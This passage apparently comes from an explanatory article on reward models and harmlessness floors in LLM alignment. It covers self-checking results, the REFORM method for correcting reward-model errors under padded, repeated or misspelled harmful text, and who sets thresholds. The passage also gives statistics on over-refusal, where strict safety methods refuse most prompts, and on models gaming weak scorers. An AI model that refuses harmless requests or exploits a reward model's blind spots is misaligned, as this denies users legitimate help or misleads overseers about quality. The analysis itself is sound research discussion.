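| Trained to follow the rules | GPT-4o | 52.0% | 0.0% |
| Safety training removed | Nobody | 15.8% | 34.3% |
| Safety training removed | The same model | 15.8% | 34.3% |
| Safety training removed | GPT-4o | 15.8% | 0.0% |

When the trained model checked its own answers, it rejected about three good answers for every bad one. The model without safety training caught no bad answers. GPT-4o's perfect results were guaranteed because it also graded the answers, but they show how much a safety floor could achieve with a perfect scorer.

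A provider can allow for scoring errors by raising the floor. If a scorer is never wrong by more than 1.5 points, requiring a measured score of at least 6.5 guarantees a true score of at least 5. Even with accurate scores, the higher floor would also reject (7, 6) on the first prompt and every answer on the second. A more accurate scorer therefore makes a floor less restrictive as well as safer.

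Developers can also look for a reward model's mistakes and train on them. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) introduce one such method, REFORM, in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*. REFORM uses the reward model to guide a search for good answers that it scores low and bad answers that it scores high. It runs this search for the 5% of training pairs likely to influence the reward model most, adds the mistakes to the training data with corrected labels, and retrains the model.

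This added about 10% to the training data. The new reward models were more robust on average when the researchers padded answers, repeated harmful phrases or misspelled harmful words, though they did slightly worse with capital letters. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on Anthropic-HH and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails. With 512 test pairs each, these drops amount to about three and nine pairs, small enough to be chance.

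REFORM is a useful repair, but Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim it makes a reward model universally robust. It can't find every mistake, and the tests used a fixed list of changes rather than an attacker looking for new weaknesses in the repaired model. An accuracy of 63–67% on ordinary pairs is also weak support for a strict floor, although a pass-or-fail check on clearly dangerous answers may be easier than ranking two similar ones.

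### The cost in refused answers

A floor can make a model refuse harmless requests, especially when most requests are harmless. Suppose 100 of 100,000 answers are harmful, and a checker catches 95% of those but wrongly rejects 1% of the harmless ones. It stops 95 harmful answers and 999 harmless ones. This may be worth it if the harmful answers are instructions that could kill someone, but it clearly isn't if they are mildly rude jokes.

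Trying to remove the last bit of harm can make a model refuse many more prompts. In Karmakar and colleagues' comparison, the method with the highest safety grade, 0.991, refused 66.6% of prompts, while the unsteered model scored 0.975 and refused 29.9%. Neither used a floor, but a very strict one could have much the same effect.

Refusals can also do harm. Banerjee and colleagues argue that refusing to engage with someone in distress "abandons users when support matters". A scorer that automatically gives refusals full marks for harmlessness would not count this harm. A better one would score a supportive answer that leaves out dangerous details above a refusal.

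On the other hand, a moderate harmlessness floor can cause less over-caution than a high harmlessness weight. Once an answer meets the floor, extra harmlessness raises its score only if the user gives harmlessness some weight. On the first prompt, a user who wants help can get the (7, 6) answer with a floor of 5, but a harmlessness weight above 0.5 would give them the (4, 9) answer.

### Who decides where the floor lies?

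*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* calls finding a suitable threshold "not particularly challenging in practice". Measuring how often answers above a threshold are harmful may be easy, but someone still has to decide whether a rate such as one in ten is acceptable, and that decision should depend on the kind of harm.

There is a good case for giving providers the final say over harm to others, because the people at risk don't set the weights. Providers can also see patterns of misuse that a single customer can't. But a provider's rules can impose one society's norms on another. Zhang and colleagues give the example of alcohol, which is legal for adults in most Western countries but prohibited in many others. They ask whose values should take priority but don't answer.

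Their review process offers a compromise, though it gives organisations more choice than individuals. One of their test cases is a publisher in Arab and Islamic regions that forbids stories featuring alcohol. The company can tighten or loosen the rules, while people using its product have to accept the result. Tightening is usually safe when users do it for themselves, but it could keep useful information from them when someone else does it, so a review should check for that too.

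Users should be free to set the weights on brevity, humour and tone, since they mostly bear the consequences themselves. Truthfulness is a harder case. *ProSocialAlign* lets users trade it against empathy, which might suit a person who wants comfort before facts, but the same setting could produce false medical reassurance or an article that misleads other people. A provider could let users decide how gently the model tells the truth while keeping a minimum standard of accuracy.
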